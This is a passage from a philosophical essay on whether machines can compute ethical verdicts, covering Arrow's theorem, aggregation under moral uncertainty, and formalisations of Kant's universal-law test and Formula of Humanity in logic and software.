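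Discounting avoids the gaps by giving later well-being less weight. If each year counts for 99% of the year before, an endless future in which every year is worth 1 has a total value of 100. Such totals are also easy to approximate, because everything after the first 2,000 years adds less than a millionth to the total of 100. But the verdicts are no longer impartial, since at this rate one death today counts for more than 150 deaths 500 years from now. The economist Frank Ramsey called discounting future enjoyments ethically indefensible. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) recount that Kenneth Arrow rather reluctantly accepted the argument that no satisfactory ranking of infinite lists treats everyone equally.

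A utilitarian can discount future money without caring less about future people, because a pound may do less good for someone in the future if people are richer by then. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that this adjustment is appropriate only for very small changes in individual wealth, and that the discount rate for time itself can plausibly be zero.

Uncertainty about survival can also justify smaller weights. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, well-being in the distant future counts for less because it may never happen. If annual well-being is at most 1, the expected total is then at most about 1,000, and everyone who does exist still counts equally. This repair doesn't change any utilitarian verdicts, because the calculation should already include the probability that civilisation survives. But the expected total can be infinite again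 if the machine assigns even a small probability to the risk falling towards zero and civilisation becoming permanently safe.

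## Combining many rankings into one

The second obstacle on Hale's list is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It applies to procedures that use each person's ranking of the options but not how strongly anyone feels. Arrow left out strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose a hospital has one bed left. It promised the bed to Amir, Beth would benefit most from it, and Cora is the sickest. Three doctors rank the patients from first to last:

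- Doctor 1: Amir, Beth, Cora
- Doctor 2: Beth, Cora, Amir
- Doctor 3: Cora, Amir, Beth

Doctors 1 and 3 prefer Amir to Beth, doctors 1 and 2 prefer Beth to Cora, and doctors 2 and 3 prefer Cora to Amir. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever gets the bed, there is another patient whom two of the three doctors prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

### Arrow's conditions

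Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. He took a fixed, finite group of people and a fixed set of options. Each person has a ranking, possibly with ties, and a profile is a list of everyone's rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on a rule that turns profiles into group preferences:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every possible profile.
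- **Social ordering:** for every profile, the rule returns a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile and for every pair of options.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if each person compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the group ranking also compares x and y the same way in both.

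The theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. Majority voting fails only the second, because it can produce cycles. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions but not transitivity leads to a cycle through all the available options.

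Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Any rule for combining their rankings is a table with one row per profile, which a program can store. Arrow's theorem implies that every table with a ranking in each row breaks at least one of the other conditions. Since no table meets them all, the problem is not a limit of computation, and a wise human judge couldn't solve it either.

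Arrow's theorem limits which theories of aggregation are consistent. No set of verdicts can satisfy a theory that requires all five conditions, so a machine has nothing to match. A theory that drops one condition may be consistent, and if it is, Arrow's theorem gives no reason to think its verdicts are uncomputable. In the case of the engineer in custody, by contrast, the theory had a definite verdict, but no algorithm could always find it.

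### The price of escaping

A utilitarian who can compare different people's utilities avoids Arrow's theorem, because these utilities contain more information than rankings. Suppose doctor 1 gives Amir, Beth and Cora utilities of 10, 9 and 0, doctor 2 gives them 0, 10 and 2, and doctor 3 gives them 1, 0 and 10. These numbers fit the rankings above, and the totals are 11, 19 and 12, so Beth gets the bed. Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities alone don't remove the impossibility. If they weren't comparable between people, we could change the winner by rescaling one doctor's numbers, as in the case of Jones and Smith.

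If an odd number of people grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, ranking the options by their middle grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. This works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards might differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's shows that no method can meet all the conditions.

Another escape is to restrict the profiles. Suppose three people share a thermostat with settings of 16, 19 and 22 degrees. One likes it as hot as possible, one as cold as possible, and the third prefers 19, then 22. Everyone has a favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite (here, 19 degrees) first. The doctors' rankings can't fit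 this pattern however we line up the patients, because the patient in the middle would never be anyone's last choice, and each patient is last on one doctor's list. A machine can therefore rely on majority voting when people disagree along a single scale, but promises, benefits and needs don't lie on one.

A rule can also drop independence. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The rule is easy to compute and always gives a ranking, but voters can gain by lying about their preferences, an objection Borda is said to have answered by saying that he intended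 his scheme for honest people.

Finally, a rule could produce something weaker than a ranking, in which strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that some group of people then forms an oligarchy, which means that the rule follows them when they all agree and never overrules any of them. If all three doctors are oligarchs, the rule treats every pair of patients as tied, because the doctors disagree about each pair. A machine could then permit any choice, but even in a hospital with a thousand doctors, all of them oligarchs, a single dissenter would be enough to make a pair tied.

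### Infinitely many voters

Computability does matter if the group is infinite. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that rules meeting all of Arrow's conditions exist for infinite groups. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023), a survey of this research, recounts that Kirman and Sondermann later proved the result again using a mathematical structure called an ultrafilter.

An ultrafilter classifies some sets of people as large. For any set of people, either that set or the set of everyone else is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. Fishburn uses an ultrafilter in which no finite set is large. Society prefers x to y whenever the people who prefer x to y form a large set. This rule can't produce a cycle of strict preferences. If society prefers x to y and y to z, the people who hold both preferences form a large set, and they all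 prefer x to z, so society does too. Nobody is a dictator, because a set of one person is finite and therefore not large.

To apply the rule, someone has to know which sets are large, such as whether the even-numbered people or the odd-numbered people form a large set. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, asked whether an algorithm could apply such a rule. Mihara numbered the people 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assumed that the algorithm receives programs that determine, for any number, which of two options that person prefers or whether they are indifferent. The algorithm must then work out which option society prefers. Mihara proved that any rule that respects unanimity and independence and has such an algorithm for each pair of options has a dictator.

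The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, suppose person n prefers the first option if the program stops within n steps, and the second otherwise. If the program stops at step 5,000, everyone from person 5,000 onwards prefers the first option. Only finitely many people disagree, so the first option wins under any rule without a dictator. If the program never stops, everyone prefers the second option, so it wins. An algorithm that always identified the winner would therefore solve the halting problem. If the rule has a dictator, the algorithm only has to look up that person's preference.

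An infinite society could consist of all future generations. Mihara also describes a version with finitely many people. A drug regulator asks experts which policy they would prefer for a new medicine in each of infinitely many possible futures, and treats each expert in each future as a separate voter. The dictator would be one expert in one possible future. Her preference for that future would decide the policy, whatever she and her colleagues preferred for the other futures.

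If we considered only finitely many futures, a table could compute any rule, but Arrow's original theorem would apply, so any rule that met his other conditions would still have a dictator. Mihara later gave a concrete rule without a dictator for infinite societies, but computing it requires an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no algorithm can.

### A rule that is slow to apply

Other rules are computable but impractical. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a way to choose a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. The winner is the candidate who would need the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in voters' rankings to beat every rival in a majority vote.

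Suppose seven doctors vote on the bed. Three share doctor 1's ranking, two share doctor 2's and two share doctor 3's. Amir beats Beth 5–2, Beth beats Cora 5–2, and Cora beats Amir 4–3. If one doctor who ranks them Beth, Cora, Amir swaps the last two, Amir beats both rivals, so his score is 1. Beth needs two more doctors to prefer her to Amir, and Cora needs two more to prefer her to Beth, so each scores 2 and Amir wins with the lowest score.

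An algorithm can always find the scores, because moving a candidate to the top of every list is enough to win, and there are only finitely many smaller changes to try. But with 30 candidates and 100 voters, there can be up to 30¹⁰⁰ ways to move one candidate up the lists, a number with 148 digits. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that deciding whether a candidate has won is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, later worked out exactly how hard it is, and noted that most natural voting rules have obvious fast algorithms.

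Bartholdi and colleagues also suggested that any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. The Borda count needs only addition, so any such theorem must use a standard of fairness that the Borda count fails.

### Ethical theories as voters

Designers who are unsure which ethical theory is right could combine several, weighting each by their credence in it, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where possible. The number t(a) represents how strongly theory t supports act a, and the agent chooses the act with the largest Σ c(t) × t(a), where c(t) is the credence in t. This is the formula for expected utility with theories in place of states of the world.

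Many theories don't supply such numbers. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Even theories that do supply numbers may not share a common unit. For example, a theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty and utilitarianism requires it, but without a common unit we can't tell which theory has more at stake.

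If designers use only rankings, they face Arrow's problem again. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that a theory's influence should depend on its credence rather than the size of its numbers. It points out that any non-random voting system that satisfies unanimity and independence must then be a dictatorship, in which one theory always determines the result. The simplest dictatorship is to follow whichever theory has the most credence. This is easy to compute, but a theory with a credence of 0.4 can prevail over several others that agree and have a combined credence of 0.6. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that can give one theory strict priority over another. In its example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favours waiting, so no plan is best under both. If the two have equal priority, the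 planner needs another way to choose.

The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem applies to moral criteria. She argued that a doctor might have ranked the three patients differently, but a criterion can rank them in only one way, so we have no reason to demand a rule that handles every profile. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) similarly avoids the theorem for tests that rank AI models on several measures, by restricting which combinations of rankings can arise. Hurley's reply removes one of Arrow's conditions, but a single profile can still contain a cycle, as the doctors' rankings do. Arrow's theorem also has single-profile versions, which apply to rules that must treat two pairs of acts alike whenever the same theories take the same sides on both.

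MacAskill and colleagues choose the Borda count when theories supply only rankings. *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty* explains how it works with credences. For each theory, an act scores one point for every act ranked below it, multiplied by the credence in that theory, and these scores are added up. Suppose a theory of promises, with a credence of 0.4, shares doctor 1's ranking, a theory of benefit (0.35) shares doctor 2's, and a theory of need (0.25) shares doctor 3's. Amir scores 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.05, Beth scores 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1, and Cora scores 0.85, so Beth gets the bed. If Cora moves to another hospital, Amir scores 0.65 and Beth 0.35, so Amir gets the bed, although no theory's ranking of Amir relative to Beth has changed.

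Voting can also go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and a machine considers three proposals. Each proposal is a gain of 1 according to two of the theories and a loss of 5 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. The machine accepts all three proposals by majority vote, and the combined result is a loss of 3 according to every theory. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this kind of problem affects the Borda count and other approaches that avoid comparing value between theories.

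A program would also need a common format for its inputs. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney points out that some theories measure how good each act is, some only rank acts, and some only sort them into permitted and forbidden. No single combining rule suits all three kinds. Tarsney tentatively prefers combining them in stages as the least bad option.

### A robot that adjusts the weights

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that dozens of patients may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6, and a theory of duty has a credence of 0.4. The theory of duty has one rule, which is to fight fires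 where someone is in immediate danger.

FROBO's computer is too weak to predict reliably how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for the left room. The weights for utilitarianism and the theory of duty become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1. The right room doesn't require this prediction, so its weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the theory of duty, and the right room scores 0 and 3. The weighted totals are about 0.13 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO saves the patient. Without the adjustment, the totals would have been 0.6 and 1.2, and FROBO would have made the same choice.

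It does make a difference in their other example. Here the second theory is a form of utilitarianism that follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates. It scores the left room 4 and the right room 3, while ordinary utilitarianism still scores them 1 and 0. The second theory's score for the right room comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight, while every other weight is multiplied by 0.1. After rescaling, the left room totals 2.2 and the right room about 2.61. FROBO therefore goes right even though both theories rank the left room higher, which violates weak Pareto. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of combining rules and adjustments.

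They don't consider the violation a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of women than of men, but the university admitted a larger share of men overall because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

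The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify FROBO's choice. Suppose we add 3 to both of ordinary utilitarianism's scores, making them 4 and 3. The theory still prefers the left room by the same margin, but the totals are now 4 and 3, so FROBO goes left. If the weights were the same for both rooms, the change would raise both totals equally and wouldn't affect FROBO's choice. When the weights differ between rooms, the choice depends on where each theory puts its zero, which may be arbitrary.

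The adjustment also makes a weak computer a reason to doubt utilitarianism. On Bales's distinction, a weak computer is only a reason to doubt the robot's method of applying the theory. FROBO could instead keep its credence in utilitarianism at 0.6 and include the uncertainty in the utilitarian calculation, by giving some probability to an early end to the blockade. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences by these formulas, or that machines should.

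### What the combined verdicts should match

Hale's claim compares a procedure with an ethical theory, but it is unclear which theory a machine that combines several theories' rankings should match. The Borda count gave the same verdict about Beth as the theory of benefit, but a different one once Cora had left. Over many cases, its verdicts will differ from those of every theory whose rankings it combines.

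A program's verdicts could be judged against the combining rule itself. A program that computes Borda scores matches the Borda rule exactly if it uses the rankings the theories imply. But MacAskill and colleagues offer their rules as an account of what is appropriate for someone who is unsure about ethics, and Tarsney treats such accounts as theories of rational choice. A machine could therefore follow such a rule perfectly and still act wrongly according to whichever ethical theory is true.

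Another possible standard is public opinion. Szabo and Modgil use credences to represent the share of people who favour each theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on aligning AI with human values, likewise describes the task as finding fair principles for including people's different values. We could test a machine that follows this standard against Arrow's conditions, but it would succeed if it treated people's views fairly, whether or not those views were correct.

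Some proposals don't give a fixed verdict for each case. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The version they favour uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Two identical hospitals could then follow the procedure correctly and give the bed to different patients. To check a machine that follows this procedure, we would have to compare probabilities instead of verdicts.

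## Testing a Kantian maxim by machine

Kantian ethics looks easier to compute than utilitarianism, because its best-known test doesn't require adding up future effects or comparing different people's feelings. Immanuel Kant, writing in 1785, judged an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. A maxim combines an act with a purpose, as in "I will make a false promise in order to get money". Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on maxims that they can also will as laws for everyone. The test is whether they can will this without contradicting themselves, regardless of whether they would like everyone to act that way.

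### The universal-law test as a procedure

Some of Kant's recent followers have turned the formula into a step-by-step test, which, as the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes it, begins by identifying the maxim. A version for a machine could have six steps:

1. State the maxim in the form "In circumstances C, I will do A to achieve G".
2. Replace "I" with "everyone", and suppose that everyone acts on the result.
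3. Add the facts about how the world would then work.
4. Suppose that the agent acts on the maxim in that world. If the act can no longer achieve its purpose, there is a contradiction in conception, and the maxim is forbidden.
5. Check whether that world rules out anything that the agent must will as a rational being. If it does, there is a contradiction in the will, and the maxim is forbidden.
6. Otherwise, permit the maxim.

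Suppose Karli needs money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay. The example comes from *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026), but the notation here is simpler. Let N(x) mean that x needs money, F(x) that x makes a false promise to repay, and L(x) that x gets a loan by promising. Karli's maxim is to do F when N holds, in order to achieve L. Applied to everyone, it becomes ∀x(N(x) → F(x)), which means that everyone who needs money makes a false promise to repay.

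Step 3 adds the fact that lenders would then stop believing promises. If ∀x(N(x) → F(x)) is true, then L(y) is false for every y. In step 4, Karli acts on her maxim and gets her loan, so L(k) is true, where k stands for Karli. But the law and the fact together imply that L(k) is false. This is a contradiction in conception, so the maxim is forbidden and the machine can skip the last two steps. In the actual world there is no contradiction, because some people who need money are honest.

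Suppose that Karli resolves never to help anyone, to have more time for leisure. People could still have leisure in a world without help, at least for a while, so the maxim passes step 4. But Karli needs other people's help to stay alive, and she must be alive to will anything, so the maxim fails step 5. For Kantians, a contradiction in conception gives a strict duty never to do the act, while a contradiction in the will gives a looser duty, in this case to help some people some of the time.

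Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction in step 4. On the logical reading, the act must become impossible, as promising would if nobody believed promises. Murder would remain possible however many people committed it, so this reading doesn't forbid murder. On the teleological reading, universal adoption must conflict with purposes that people have by nature, such as happiness. The steps above follow the practical reading, championed by Christine Korsgaard, on which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat the maxim's purpose. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, illustrates this reading with a mother who kills her crying children to sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her as a baby. The practical reading has trouble forbidding some other killings, though. A man who wants his enemy dead and doesn't care what happens to himself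 afterwards could still achieve his purpose if everyone did the same.

### Facts, and rules with exceptions

Without the fact about lenders, Karli's maxim would have passed the test, because "everyone who needs money makes a false promise" does not by itself contradict "Karli gets a loan". In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) warned that a bare consistency test may be vacuous and forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. He considered adding further maxims and "buttressing" rules.

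Kant seems to have used such rules. McDonald (2022) explains in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that Kant's argument against suicide from self-love assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers argued that such rules hold in general but have exceptions, since even Kant might have allowed someone to die to save the people they loved. Ordinary logic can't easily represent rules with exceptions because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. When rules have exceptions, new information can overturn an earlier verdict. For example, a machine might infer that Jan will lend Karli the money because lenders usually believe promises, then withdraw the inference when it learns that two other friends have already cheated Jan.

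*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2006) compares three ways to build the test. One deduces verdicts directly from facts, another uses commonsense rules with exceptions, and a third treats moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs. The commonsense version seems closest to how people reason about promises, but it makes the machine's task harder because a rule such as "assume that lenders believe promises unless this contradicts something else you know" requires a consistency check every time the machine uses it.

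The facts must also come from somewhere, and logic can't supply them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divide the work explicitly. Ethics supplies a "test proposition" for each plan of action, and observation, possibly with the help of machine learning, determines whether the proposition is true. If an agent a takes reasons C to justify act A, the proposition is

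◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

The arrow means that an agent regards the reasons as justifying the act, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, agent a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's own reasons still apply and a still acts on them.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a thief steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so the proposition is false and the theft is wrong. In another example, an ambulance uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan is unethical. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. The answers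 would be reasonable evidence, but people are often wrong about what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

McDonald objects that the principle covers only contradictions in conception. A society in which everyone ignores people in need is possible, as Kant accepted, so the plan to ignore them passes. Kim and colleagues add two requirements, to maximise utility and to respect other people's autonomy. Maximising utility would often require helping, and the verdict would then match Kant's, but for a utilitarian reason.

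### One act, many maxims

The procedure judges maxims, and the same act can fit many of them. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes the test because hardly anyone is called John Doe, so trust would survive if everyone followed it. Kantians call this the tailoring objection. Olson adds that a murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Harmless acts can also fail the test. Taking the earliest train to get a seat isn't wrong, but the plan would fail if everyone did it.

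Programmers have tried to limit the choice. Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim, partly to prevent tailoring. Olson also replaces names with variables by a fixed rule. The agent and anything named in the purpose become "every", and anything named only in the act becomes "some", so Karli's false promise to Jan becomes a false promise by everyone to someone. Kim and colleagues require the maxim to state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, so their thief's plan refers to an item in a shop, not a watch. Singh leaves the selection of relevant circumstances to future work.

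One could reply that the only correct maxim is the one the agent actually acts on. John Doe would lie just as readily under another name, so his name isn't part of his maxim. Choosing the maxim would then be a question about psychology, which a truthful input could settle. But people often don't know exactly why they act, and Olson reports that the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill thought that describing an act properly probably takes moral judgement. If they are right, someone has to make part of the moral decision before the machine receives its input, and any agreement with Kant is the result of the program and that person together.

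### When no contradiction turns up

Even if the maxim and the facts are settled, the machine still has to determine whether they are consistent. First-order logic is the standard language for expressing "every", "some" and relations between things, such as "x makes a promise to y". In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved results which imply that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent.

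A machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none. It can therefore identify every forbidden maxim but not every permitted one, just as the robot guard could identify every guilty engineer but not every innocent one.

A moral example is easy to construct, though artificial. Suppose a free email service will run a program B once everyone has signed up, and delete all its addresses if B ever stops. The maxim "I will sign up to have a permanent address" defeats its own purpose if and only if B eventually stops. First-order sentences can describe how B runs, so an algorithm that gave the right verdict for every such service would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Stenseke likewise counts logic among the sources of undecidability for machines that follow moral rules.

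Restricting the language avoids the problem. The sentences about Karli used three predicates, N, F and L, each describing one person at a time. Three predicates distinguish at most 2³ = 8 kinds of people, and a set of such sentences is consistent if and only if it is true of some population of eight or fewer. A program can check all these populations. But this language can't express "x makes a promise to y, and y believes x", so it can't distinguish a lender who has been deceived from one who has not.

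A machine could also keep the full language and run two searches at once, one for a contradiction and one for a finite population in which all the sentences are true. One of the searches will succeed unless the sentences are consistent but true only of infinite populations. For example, given the ordinary facts about "earlier", "Everyone has received help from someone born earlier" can be true only of an infinite population, because in any finite one somebody was born first or tied for first. Maxims about real people rarely require infinite populations, so this exception matters less in practice than the time the searches may take.

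### Proofs about promises, murder and jokes

Olson's logic can express more than either restricted language. It has operators for what an agent wills, what an act causes, and what purpose an act serves. An agent who acts for a purpose must take the act to be a cause of that purpose. Agents also will whatever follows from what they will, and can't will both a thing and its opposite. A maxim is permitted if and only if no contradiction follows from willing both the maxim and its universal version, so a machine testing a permitted maxim may search forever. Olson's three main proofs all derive contradictions, which a machine can always find eventually if they exist.

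The proof about Karli assumes that someone else also wants money to travel, that a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. The last assumption is too strong. It implies that Karli's own false promise is enough to destroy all trust, so her maxim contradicts itself before anyone universalises it. If anyone had ever made a false promise to repay, the same assumptions would also forbid Karli to borrow honestly. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most".

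The proof about murder does use the universal law. Karli wants to kill a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Someone else wants to be hired over her, so if everyone acted on her maxim, that person would kill her, and the murder would not make her position secure. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient has a different purpose, to save her life, and the cutting would still achieve it if all surgeons did the same. Olson concludes that the surgeon's maxim is permitted.

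The logic also derives that Karli must help somebody. But it defines a duty as a ban on doing the opposite for the same purpose, so the derived duty is to help others in order to have leisure, which is not what Kant meant.

Singh implemented the test in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can find many automatically. The program adds about 100 lines of code to an existing version of dyadic deontic logic, which can express that an act is obligatory in a given context. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. A maxim is effective for an agent if the goal comes about exactly when the agent acts on the maxim. The rule is that a maxim is prohibited if universal adoption would make it ineffective. A companion tool that searches for small models found one with a single world and two people, which showed that the rule is consistent with the logic.

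Singh applied the program to lies and jokes, using the assumption that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program prohibits the lie because a liar's goal requires that someone believe the falsehood, and permits the joke because a joker's goal doesn't. It also permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard had argued that this is permissible because the murderer conceals his intentions, so you are lying to a liar. Singh encoded her assumptions, but according to a comment in the proof, they are too weak to yield a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without her argument, and adding further facts about murderers might reverse it.

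Singh also tested the program, the underlying logic alone and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation for eight properties that Kantians would expect, such as that obligations never conflict. The underlying logic had none of them, Kroy's version had two and Singh's had all eight. But Singh used these tests while developing the program, so they are weaker evidence than new tests would be.

The formula for one of Singh's definitions differs from what Singh meant. Singh found that the rule leads to inconsistency unless it covers only "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is not well formed. But the published formula requires "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" and "if the circumstances hold, the agent acts" both to be false in every possible world. In standard logic, an if-then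 statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the formula is taken literally, a maxim is therefore well formed only if its circumstances always hold, its goal is never achieved and the agent never acts on it. There is then no world in which everyone acts on the maxim, so "if everyone acts on it, it is ineffective" is trivially true, and the rule prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes. On this reading, the proof that jokes are permissible would have to rest on assumptions that contradict each other.

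### People as means

Kant also stated his principle as the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote a program for it as part of a Python library called HERA. The user lists the possible acts, their consequences, the goals of each act, the people involved, and whether each act or consequence affects each person for better or worse. Every item is either true or false, and the causal links can't form loops, so the program can work out the consequences one after another and always stops.

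A person is treated as an end if at least one goal of the act benefits them and no goal harms them. A person is treated as a means if they are affected by something that helps to bring about a goal. The act is permitted if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end. This gives the following verdicts:

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob kills himself because he is in pain | Forbidden | His goal, death, doesn't benefit him |
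| Bob has a limb amputated to survive | Permitted | His goal, survival, benefits him |
| Bob gives Alice flowers only to please Celia | Forbidden | Alice's happiness is a means but not a goal |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice and plans never to repay it | Forbidden | His goal harms Alice |
| Bob lets Alice drown | Permitted | He doesn't use her |

Lindner and Bentzen add a rule for the last case. Among the permitted acts, the agent must choose one whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob has to rescue Alice. They couldn't represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because a life of leisure and a life of art both benefit Bob.

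They also offer a broader definition, on which an act treats people as means if any of its direct consequences affects them. In the trolley problem, the two definitions give different verdicts on diverting the trolley to save five people. The narrower definition permits it because the death of the one person on the other track doesn't help to save the five. The broader definition forbids it because that person is affected and none of the agent's goals benefits them.

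The program's verdicts follow mechanically from its input, but the user makes most of the moral judgements when choosing that input. Bob wants to die because he is in pain. If the user entered relief from pain as Bob's goal and counted relief as a benefit to him, the program would classify his suicide as permissible. Lindner and Bentzen would reply that a dead man can't benefit from anything, a philosophical claim that the program can't check. McDonald doubts that a machine could determine from descriptive facts alone who counts as a person, or when someone is being treated merely as a means.

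### Can a programmed machine be a Kantian agent?

Ryan Tonkens raised a different objection in 2009. A Kantian moral agent must be rational, free and able to act from duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant saw the categorical imperative as the law of an autonomous will, one that governs itself. A machine that can only follow its program isn't free in this sense. If its designers somehow made it free, they would have created a moral agent as a tool for their own purposes, which the Formula of Humanity seems to forbid. Tonkens concluded that building Kantian machines conflicts with Kantian ethics.

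Hale could accept all of this, because his claim concerns only a procedure's verdicts. A program could correctly classify Karli's maxim without having a will of its own, as a calculator can add without understanding numbers. This reply is less simple when the machine itself acts, because if it has no will, it has no maxim to test. Kim and colleagues address this problem by treating the designer of an autonomous vehicle's software as the agent and applying the test to the designer's plan.

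Tonkens concludes that building such a machine is wrong. This is also a verdict, so a program that matched Kant's theory would have to get this case right too. The verdict from Lindner and Bentzen's program would probably depend on whether its user had listed the new machine among the people affected.

### Which Kant each program could match

If its definition of well-formed maxims were repaired, Singh's program could match the prohibitions of the practical reading for any maxim and facts that someone supplies, as long as Isabelle finds the proofs. It has no separate test for contradictions in the will, but Olson's logic adds one. Kim and colleagues have a criterion but not yet a program, because they don't define a system of deduction. Their principles also combine Kantian ideas with utilitarian ones. Lindner and Bentzen's program exactly matches their own version of the Formula of Humanity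 on every case that a user can enter, but they state that they were not aiming for a correct interpretation of Kant.

Kant presented his formulas as versions of a single principle, so programs that captured them correctly should agree. Bob's maxim of giving flowers to one person to please another passes the universal-law test, because the flowers would presumably still please people if everyone acted on it. But Lindner and Bentzen's program forbids it. If Kant was right that his formulas are equivalent, at least one of these procedures gives a verdict that differs from his theory's.

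## Learning verdicts from examples instead of rules

The programs described so far apply rules that people have written. Some philosophers think that no written rules could capture morality. An engineer might respond by training a machine on examples of right and wrong acts instead. Whether this could succeed depends on exactly what these philosophers deny.

### McDowell on uncodifiable morality

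*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) develops Aristotle's idea that general statements about how to behave hold only for the most part. On this view, a kind person knows what to do through a sensitivity, similar to perception, to what each situation requires. This takes more than gentleness, because a kind person also has to see when the important fact is that somebody has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody else.

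If moral knowledge could be codified, we could reconstruct each good decision as a deduction from a general principle and a fact about the case. McDowell finds this implausible for any adult moral outlook. He thinks that however subtle the code, its own author would find some cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. For example, you can leave a pleasant party to comfort a friend without ranking friends above parties in every situation. You see your friend's trouble as the fact that matters in this one.

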